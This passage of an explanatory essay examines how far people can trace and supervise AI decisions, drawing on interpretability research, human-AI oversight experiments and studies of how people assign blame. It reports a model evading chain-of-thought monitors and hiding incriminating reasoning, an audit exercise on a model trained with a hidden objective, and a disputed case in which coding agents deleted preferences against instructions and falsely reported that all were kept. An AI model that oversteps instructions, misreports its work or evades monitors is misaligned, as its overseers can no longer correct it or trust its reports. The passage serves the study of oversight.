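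The teacher can always inspect the poster, reject it and try again. Trying again gives her some influence, although people in Vafa and colleagues' study often could not get a model to reproduce a picture they had in front of them. Step 3 therefore holds for the details a user names, but not for most others. The teacher named neither the caricature nor the copied clock tower, the details most likely to get her into trouble.

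## How far a complex automated decision can be traced

The teacher can at least match the castle on her poster to a word she typed, but the doctor can't do the same with a rank of 41, which doesn't resemble anything in the man's record. According to step 4 of the tracing argument, nobody else could connect the rank to the record either, because the rank depends on too many variables in combination. But engineers have methods for tracing such decisions, and some of these methods give a partial explanation.

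### Two variables that matter only together

Suppose two of the ranking system's variables record whether a patient takes drug A and drug B. For an otherwise typical patient, it estimates the risk of deterioration as follows:

| | Not taking drug B | Taking drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking drug A | 2% | 2% |
| Taking drug A | 2% | 30% |

Neither drug raises the risk by itself, but the two together raise it by 28 percentage points. The doctor might want to know how many of those points come from drug A. If a patient on both drugs stopped taking either one, the estimated risk would fall by 28 points. Crediting each drug with 28 points would give a total of 56, twice the whole increase, so 28 cannot be drug A's share.

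When a decision depends on only two variables, explaining it doesn't require giving each variable a share of the result, because "drugs A and B are dangerous together" is a complete explanation. The explanation gets longer if the danger also depends on the patient's kidneys, age and last meal. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and for 3,000 variables the number of combinations is 904 digits long. No system learns a separate rule for each combination, so a shorter description exists, even if it is only the system's own parameters. But that description may still be far too long for a person to read, and a summary that names the three most important variables leaves out the conditions in which they matter.

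### A scorecard and a neural network

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes a strict test of transparency called simulatability. A model passes if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The credit-scoring company FICO uses a method that comes close to passing, and cites interpretability as a reason for choosing it. The method assigns a weight to each fact about an applicant, such as the number of late payments, and adds up the weights, so a clerk with the list of weights and a calculator could recompute the score.

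A neural network also multiplies and adds, but it does something else between the additions, such as replacing every negative result with zero. This small step lets variables interact. If A and B are 1 for a patient who takes the drug and 0 for one who doesn't, a single artificial neuron can reproduce the whole table above:

risk = 2 + 28 × max(0, A + B − 1)

The part in brackets is above zero only when the patient takes both drugs. A real network has thousands or billions of such neurons, and each layer uses the results of the previous layer. With 3,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in the first layer, that layer alone needs three million multiplications. A clerk who took ten seconds over each one and worked eight hours every day would need almost three years to finish, and would then have the correct numbers without knowing why the man came 41st.

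How easily a person can trace a decision depends as much on the model's size as on its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that a large enough scorecard is less transparent than a compact neural network. At ten seconds a line, the clerk would need a full working day per patient to complete a scorecard with 3,000 lines. Readable weights can also mislead. The article describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. On a scorecard, a doctor could see the odd weight beside "asthma" and question it, but she could not tell from the arithmetic where it came from.

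People who say nobody can trace a rank may therefore mean different things. With the 3,000-line scorecard, the doctor lacks only time, since she could work out any one rank in a day but not 200 before the nurses set off. With a small neural network, she may lack expertise. A specialist with tools she has never seen might discover in an afternoon that the man's rank depended on the timing of his blood tests. With a large enough network, the specialist would fail too, because no known method gives an account that is both complete and readable.

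Step 4 is true only of the large network. If the doctor has ten minutes for 200 ranks, someone at the hospital set that schedule and can answer for it. If the company's specialists could have explained the rank, the hospital could have arranged to ask them.

### Scores for each variable

Feature attribution is the most common way to explain a single prediction. It gives every variable a score for how much it pushed the result up or down. One popular method, SHAP, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together:

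1. Start from a baseline, such as the average prediction for all patients.
2. Put in the patient's real values one variable at a time, and note how much the prediction changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the variables, and average each variable's changes. (With many variables, the software uses a sample of orders or a shortcut.)

Take a patient on both drugs, with a patient on neither as the baseline. If A goes in first, it changes nothing and B adds 28 points. If B goes in first, A adds the 28. The average is 14 points each:

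score of A = ½ × (2 − 2) + ½ × (30 − 2) = 14

The scores now add up to the whole increase, a property called completeness. But suppose another system adds 14 points for each drug, whether or not the patient takes the other. A patient on both drugs again has an estimated risk of 30% and scores of 14 and 14. Stopping drug A would lower the estimate to 2% under the first system, but only to 16% under the second. A doctor who sees only the scores can't tell which system she is using.

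*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on using variables' scores to infer what a model would do if one variable changed, for example whether a predicted risk would go up or down. The theorem covers methods that are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear, meaning that if the variables don't interact, each one's score depends only on its own part of the model. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is popular for images. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Even a score of zero does not show that the variable has no effect.

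The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores may still be informative for many models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend a cruder approach: decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model many times with the variable changed. The hospital could delete drug A from the man's record and see how the model's output changes. This takes seconds and gives a correct answer about the system, but only to the question someone thought to ask.

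Different methods also give different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between their rankings of the variables was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME, another method, failed 33% to 70% of the time on a check of whether scores respond in proportion. Their scores were still much better than random ones. On a measure of faithfulness where random scores get about 0, SHAP averaged 0.62 on house prices but 0.20 to 0.35 on wine quality, where the 11 chemical variables are correlated.

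A hospital can't easily pick the most faithful explanation method, because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways. Some check how well the scores predict small changes in the output, while others check whether the top variables alone can support the prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two such measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

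Correlated variables cause a further problem when a company retrains its system. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. The two variables carry much of the same information, so equally accurate models can rely more on either one. If the lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income as the most important variable in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the other half.

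Caraker and colleagues prove that no method can rank variables in a way that is accurate for every model, stays the same when the models change, and avoids ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models brought reversals below 1%, but this meant reporting ties between variables that carry the same information.

Their result concerns a variable's importance across a whole model, so an accurate account of the one model that refused a loan could still be possible. But if the applicant's letter gives income as the main reason, and training with a different random seed would have produced a letter about debt, then the stated reason depends as much on chance in training as on the applicant.

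### Circuits inside a language model

Feature attribution compares a system's inputs with its outputs without examining the steps between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to follow those steps, mostly in language models. Many of them found single neurons hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so they train a second program to find combinations of neurons that each respond to one recognisable concept. They call these combinations features.

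In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that researchers at his company, Anthropic, used this method to find over 30 million features in its medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

Circuit tracing connects features into a sequence of steps. According to EA Crux Project's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They built a replacement model, which imitates the original but does much of its computation with readable features instead of neurons. They then ran a prompt through it and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

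When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to Austin. Anthropic's researchers checked this by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This test is much better evidence than a score, because it shows what the step does. But the researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Amodei says people had found the few known circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

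Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the mistakes to an interaction between features inside the model that detect harm and features involved in refusing requests, which drew the model's attention away from the correct option. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

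One feature accounts for most of the effect, though about nine questions still came out wrong. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and it explains a pattern across 129 questions that the researchers had built to be simple, whereas the hospital wants to know about one man and 3,000 variables.

Failing to find a cause inside a network is weak evidence that there is none. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's ranking of a language model's internal features with what happened when researchers changed the model. The two often did not match. The effect of a deletion could also spread over many features, each of which changed too little to detect. The study covers one model and one task.

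Researchers disagree about how much better these methods can get. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the setbacks of 2024 and 2025, when different teams mapped the same model and got different features. One feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text unrelated to religion. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence and that people can understand most neurons in modern models directly. In preliminary checks of one model, his company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses it examined had one main function.

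In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this result important but thinks the excitement about it went too far. Even if the 90% figure holds up, someone who knew what each neuron does would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to explain a particular case.

### Broad traits and exact words

Researchers can also control a model by turning its features up or down. Amodei mentions a version of Claude in which researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. It is harder to control details this way.

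Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with 72 targets at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest target might be an enthusiastic answer, the middle one an answer that shows enthusiasm by sounding celebratory, and the finest one an answer that contains the word "hooray". Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for hitting the target, following the instruction and reading well.

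One method of steering a model takes its average internal activity during answers that meet a target, subtracts the average for answers that don't, and adds the difference to its activity as it writes. On Gemma-2-9B, this method's combined score was around 3 for broad traits and below 0.1 for exact words. A more sophisticated method, which learns the adjustment from examples, also scored around 3 for broad traits but fell below 2 for exact words.

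Asking for the target in the prompt scored around 3 at all three levels. The finding that language models are easier to steer towards broad traits than towards fine-grained behaviour therefore applies to changing a model's internals rather than to prompting. A user who wants "hooray" in the output can just ask for it. Xu and colleagues tested fairly small models on single questions with one target at a time, so their results may not carry over to long tasks with many requirements.

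### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the hospital replaced its ranking system with such a model, the doctor could read half a page about why the man was ranked 41st. This looks like process traceability in plain English, and it needs no special tools.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, though. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint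 that had changed it.

Models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

A model's written reasoning may be good enough to catch misconduct even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and final answers. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, adds that asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them helps further.

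This advantage seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Most of this evidence comes from such tests, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar trend at Anthropic, where the new Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

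Part of Astra's reasoning never becomes words. Fortune (2026) attributes this to a design called recurrent depth and reports that it alarmed some safety researchers because they rely on the written text to see what a model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the original press report for causing undue alarm.

### What an agent's log leaves out

The ranking is a single calculation, and engineers can repeat it with one value changed. An AI agent with a general goal, such as "improve our matching software", takes a long series of actions, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. If the agent does what its user would want at 99% of its steps, and its errors are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

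A dispute in November 2026 suggests that an agent's decisions can be hard to trace even though agents usually keep a log of what they did. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports the account of Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper. He says one of his engineers told Claude to test every preference about looks that members had listed, including skin tone. The company's machine-learning lead then told Claude to keep them all unless they made the predictions worse, and Claude agreed.

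By Kozloski's account, helper agents working for Claude labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and, within an hour and a half, had set aside ethnicity and then skin tone. Two days later, Claude told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent then recommended leaving the decision to a human, but another agent deleted the preferences. Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". In November, it drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

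If the timeline is accurate, Keeper can trace the deletion to a particular agent on a particular day, but the reason for it is still disputed. Kozloski calls it ideological sabotage, and Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages work. Ideology doesn't easily explain why the same rule also removed preferences about features the matching model didn't track, such as freckles. Kozloski found the problem by asking a rival company's AI to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question, and the same AI summarised the timeline.

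A log records events in order, but an explanation also has to cover what would have happened if something had been different. To find out, Keeper could restart the agents from the day of the lead's instruction, removing the "protected trait" label in some runs and leaving it in place in others. It would need several runs of each kind, because agents don't behave identically every time. A replay can also mislead because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out, a model may detect that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in real use.

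The people at Keeper were involved in the process: they gave instructions, asked questions and got replies. But according to Kozloski, some of the replies were false, and a shortened update for the company's leaders no longer mentioned skin tone. To discover this, they would have had to read the agents' working notes, a job they had given the agents to save time.

### Tracing in time, or only afterwards

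Better interpretability would help the doctor stay in the loop only if it gave her a reason to change the man's place in the ranking before the nurses set off. She couldn't read an explanation for every patient, because 200 explanations at two minutes each would take six hours and forty minutes. A program would have to choose a few for her. It might warn her, for example, that the man would come sixth if someone had ordered his blood tests earlier. Rerunning the ranking with the time of the order changed would be enough to produce that warning. Experiments would have to test whether doctors make better decisions with such help.

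Large language models need other tools, such as the improved method Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The method uses one fixed formula per layer, so it takes much less work than drawing a circuit by hand. A company could have a program check these readings constantly and alert a person when something looks wrong. That person would be on the loop for nearly everything the model did, and in the loop only for cases the program stopped and referred to them.

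The companies' priorities have moved in this direction. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for unstated bad intentions and, after a model misbehaves, finding out why, which Lindsey compares to forensic work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more practical problems.

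So far, investigations have been more successful when the investigators had plenty of time. Anthropic had one group train a model with a hidden bad objective, then asked four other teams to find out what was wrong with it. The teams could analyse the training data, question the model and look for features inside it. Amodei describes the same kind of exercise and says that several teams succeeded, some of them making good use of interpretability tools. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and they weren't under the time pressure of having to treat a patient.

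An audit would come too late to help the man ranked 41st, though his family might want its findings whether or not the law entitles them to an explanation. It could change who is responsible for the next case. If auditors found that the system ranks patients lower when nobody has ordered blood tests for them, the medical director could have the system corrected or have nurses check those patients first. A director who read the findings and did neither could no longer claim that nobody understood the system.

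## Experiments on people who supervise AI

Explaining why the man was ranked 41st would have helped him only if the doctor had noticed that the rank was wrong and moved him up before the nurses set off. Researchers can test how often people in her position catch such mistakes. Long before hospitals used AI, they began running these tests on people who supervised autopilots and other machinery.

### Losing track of what a machine is doing

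In that older research, people are out of the loop when a machine has done the work for so long that they no longer follow what is happening. If the machine then fails, they are slow to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) suggest that operators lose skill and situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is going on and what will probably happen next.

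Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses rules to recommend decisions. When the program failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out for themselves and were passively taking in what the program did. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task at several levels of automation. They recovered worse from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the task for them.

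Neither result depends on how hard the machine is to understand. A pilot may know exactly how an autopilot works and still be out of practice when it switches off. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot failed, the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, and one of them put the aircraft into a stall.

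Supervisors can also have too much to check. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue. The duty doctor could have both problems on the same morning, because checking 200 ranks is tiring and nearly all of them look fine.

### When people have the last word

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. This gave 370 effect sizes, or measured differences in performance. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

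g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), even though a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

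A supervisor can catch most of a system's mistakes and still do harm. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If a supervisor corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules four of its right answers, only 94 answers are right. In general:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

If a system is right 95% of the time and its supervisor corrects 60% of its mistakes, the supervisor improves accuracy only if they change less than about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. As the system improves, the supervisor has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil, which fits the ResQu model's prediction that people add less to better machines.

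Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which, with the same set-up, people and AI together were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate than either alone on another. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

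### Choosing and making

The 2024 analysis also separated decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and somewhat better on creation tasks (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

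This seems to support the tracing argument that the teacher is in the loop and the doctor is not. But the evidence on creation comes from only 34 effect sizes, and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero.

The categories also differ from those in the argument. Naming a bird in a photograph counts as a decision, although anyone can look at the bird. Creation tasks measure the quality of the result, not whether the person chose its details, so a poster could get an excellent score even if it included a clock tower that nobody requested.

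Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how people and AI divide the work. A person making a picture can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with only four effect sizes, this could easily be due to chance.

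In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Hardly any of the studies had appeared in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
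| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the newer experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

The overall loss appears again with newer AI, but the contrast between decisions and creations has less support. Vaccaro and colleagues now connect better combinations with division of labour, where people and AI handle different parts of a task. They also found that AI alone did much better than people alone on decisions, while the two were about equal on creations. If the same was true of the earlier experiments, people may have done worse on decisions simply because they were overruling AI that made better decisions than they did.

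These comparisons are exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. They checked the agents' work themselves on a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when nurses rush to a healthy patient because the system ranked her first. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a worrying blood result because the system ranked the patient 41st.

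Experts make such errors too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Across 560 assessments with advice, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the figure was above or below 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 errors amount to about 7% of the assessments, but the rate must be higher among assessments where the advice was wrong, because the 560 also include those where it was correct. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

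*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the American public with West Point military cadets. The public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The cadets were more resistant to bad advice, but they did not seem similarly willing to accept good advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether cadets would also notice what an AI had missed.

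The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Correcting the list also takes the doctor extra effort. She can leave the man 41st by signing it, but to move him up she has to open his record and decide who should go down.

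### Whether explanations help

In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its answer made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The newer studies used generative AI, which may give better explanations, but the finding is a correlation across different experiments.

It also does not show that explanations help people catch wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 70 of its right answers and reject five of its ten wrong ones, so they get 75 cases right. With explanations, they accept 85 of the right answers and reject two of the wrong ones, so they get 87 cases right. Their performance improves a lot even though they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

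Experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* have found that explanations can make people rely too much on AI. Explanations reduce this overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. The doctor would get much less from the explanation "ranked 41st because of stable blood pressure". She could confirm that the patient's blood pressure was stable, but she could not tell whether it should outweigh everything else in his record.

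Fluent explanations may even make the problem worse. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Hallsworth worries that language models can sound as though they are carefully checking themselves, which encourages supervisors to stop looking for mistakes.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance. The doctor could list the ten patients who worry her most, compare her list with the ranking, and look again at anyone she listed whom the system had ranked low. This would not catch everything, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also made their own estimates first.

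### The Swedish mammography trial

Supervision can work well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists breast cancer screening among the areas where randomised trials provide the strongest evidence of benefit.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result.

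Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set out the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. They read the mammogram first without the AI's marks, and for scores of 8 and above they then switched on marks that showed suspicious spots.
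4. They decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

The radiologists could not follow the AI's calculation, but they could examine the spot it had marked and judge for themselves whether it looked like cancer. They also sometimes disagreed with the AI. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues' interim report covers about 40,000 women in the AI group. The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the top risk category, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

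If the radiologists had followed the AI, they would have recalled another 301 women. Most of these women were probably healthy, since only 82 of the eventual 53,043 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pattern held in the full trial, where the radiologists recalled 38.9% of the women in the top category.

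The trial's designers deliberately used bias. They expected a high score to make radiologists more suspicious and a low score to make them less suspicious, which would reduce both missed cancers and false alarms. The false alarm rate stayed about the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues warn that harmful bias could still develop if radiologists came to trust the AI too much.

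The benefit to patients is less certain than the detection rates suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced cancers diagnosed between screenings by 12% (82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance.

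Screening also detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues' figures are reassuring on this point, because 53 of the 76 were invasive and the number of lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue did not increase.

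The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists and the AI did better together than the AI would have done alone. It used a single AI system in one country, and most of the radiologists had over five years' experience. But it is strong evidence against the idea that people can supervise only what they can trace. The AI's risk score depends on a combination of a very large number of pixels, so on that view the radiologists would be out of the loop. Yet they rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings and still found more cancers than radiologists without AI.

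The radiologists were well placed to catch the AI's mistakes because they could see the evidence, were good at the task before the AI arrived, and learned from follow-up tests whether the women they had recalled had cancer. The increase in detection was 20% in the interim results and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have helped the radiologists learn to work with the AI. To have a similar chance of catching the AI's mistakes, the duty doctor would need time to examine patients, including some the system had ranked low, and would need to find out later which ranks had been wrong.

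### Why error rates cannot settle blame

Experiments like these show how well people supervise AI under particular conditions. Their averages do not show whether someone deserves blame, because that depends on what the person could reasonably have done. If two experts each give up a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice, both are counted as making the same error, even if one looked at the tissue again and found the AI's figure plausible while the other wanted to go home.

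People can also draw opposite moral conclusions from the same result. When participants left a wrong label uncorrected because fixing it took effort, one observer might call them lazy, and another might blame whoever designed the screen. The experiment doesn't show which observer is right, because it doesn't establish how much effort the participants should have made. Most people would expect more effort from a doctor treating a patient than from someone paid a few pence to label a photograph.

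The findings are relevant to what people should have foreseen. A hospital manager who knows that passive supervisors miss mistakes has less excuse for relying on a signature, and a doctor who knows about automation bias has a reason to look at the patients before looking at the ranking. But how much each should have done depends on their duties and what else they had to do that morning.

Supervisors may also feel less responsible than they are. Hallsworth says that people's sense of responsibility weakens when they feel they have lost control. Other people may not blame them any less. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. A hospital would do this to its duty doctor if it cut her time for checking patients but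 still had her sign the list.

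## Experiments on how people assign blame and credit

If the man ranked 41st had died, his family might have blamed the duty doctor, the hospital's managers, the company that built the system or the system itself. Psychologists study such judgments by asking people to read a short story about a harm and rate how much everyone involved is to blame. In some experiments, they vary how much a person told an AI to do, or whether anyone was in the loop.

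### A bare goal and a full instruction

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about Henry Brown, a user of a popular AI system. After Brown talks to the AI, it hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and millions of dollars disappear. Participants gave Brown and the AI separate scores from 0 to 100 for how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

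Three groups of just over 50 people each read a different version. In the first, Brown tells the AI to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at that bank, so he sets both the goal and the means. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI starts seeking money and influence for itself.

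| What Brown specified | Brown as cause | AI as cause | Blame for Brown | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Goal only | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People saw Brown as more of a cause than the AI when he specified the hacking, but saw the AI as more of a cause when he specified only the goal. An earlier group of 50 people gave similar scores after reading a slightly shorter version of the goal-only story.

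This is close to a test of coarse against detailed input. "Generate money quickly" leaves the means open, while the longer instruction specifies the one detail that caused the harm. A reader can match the hacking to Brown's words only in the story with the longer instruction, so the result fits the idea that a user's responsibility depends on input-output traceability. It does not similarly support a role for process traceability, because in both stories investigators had found out what the AI did.

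But the longer instruction is also an order to commit a crime, and that version of the story calls Brown "a malicious user". The two versions differ in his intentions as well as in the amount of detail, and either difference could explain the result. A better test would keep the intentions the same. One group could read that the teacher wrote a fifteen-word prompt, and another that she wrote a two-page prompt describing every child and balloon. In both versions, the poster would contain the same offensive caricature, which she never asked for. We can't predict from the hacking study whether people would blame her more for the longer prompt. They might blame her less, because she had taken more trouble.

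In the bottom row of the table, Brown asked the AI for nothing, yet he got as much blame on average as when he asked it for money. Some participants may have chosen a score near the middle because they were unsure. Others clearly disagreed with one another, since the standard deviation was 35 points. The average of 49 therefore doesn't mean that people generally thought he was half to blame.

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Brown or without the AI. When Brown ordered the hacking, the two estimates were almost the same (24 and 22 out of 100), but participants blamed him nearly twice as much as the AI. So they did not base blame only on causal contribution, as someone might by treating a score like those in the ResQu model as a measure of blame.

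### When the AI gives the orders

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to infiltrate the bank, Brown's average blame score was 87, the same as when he gave the AI that order, and the AI's was 57. When the AI told him only to generate money and he decided to hack the bank, his score was 94 and the AI's was 26.

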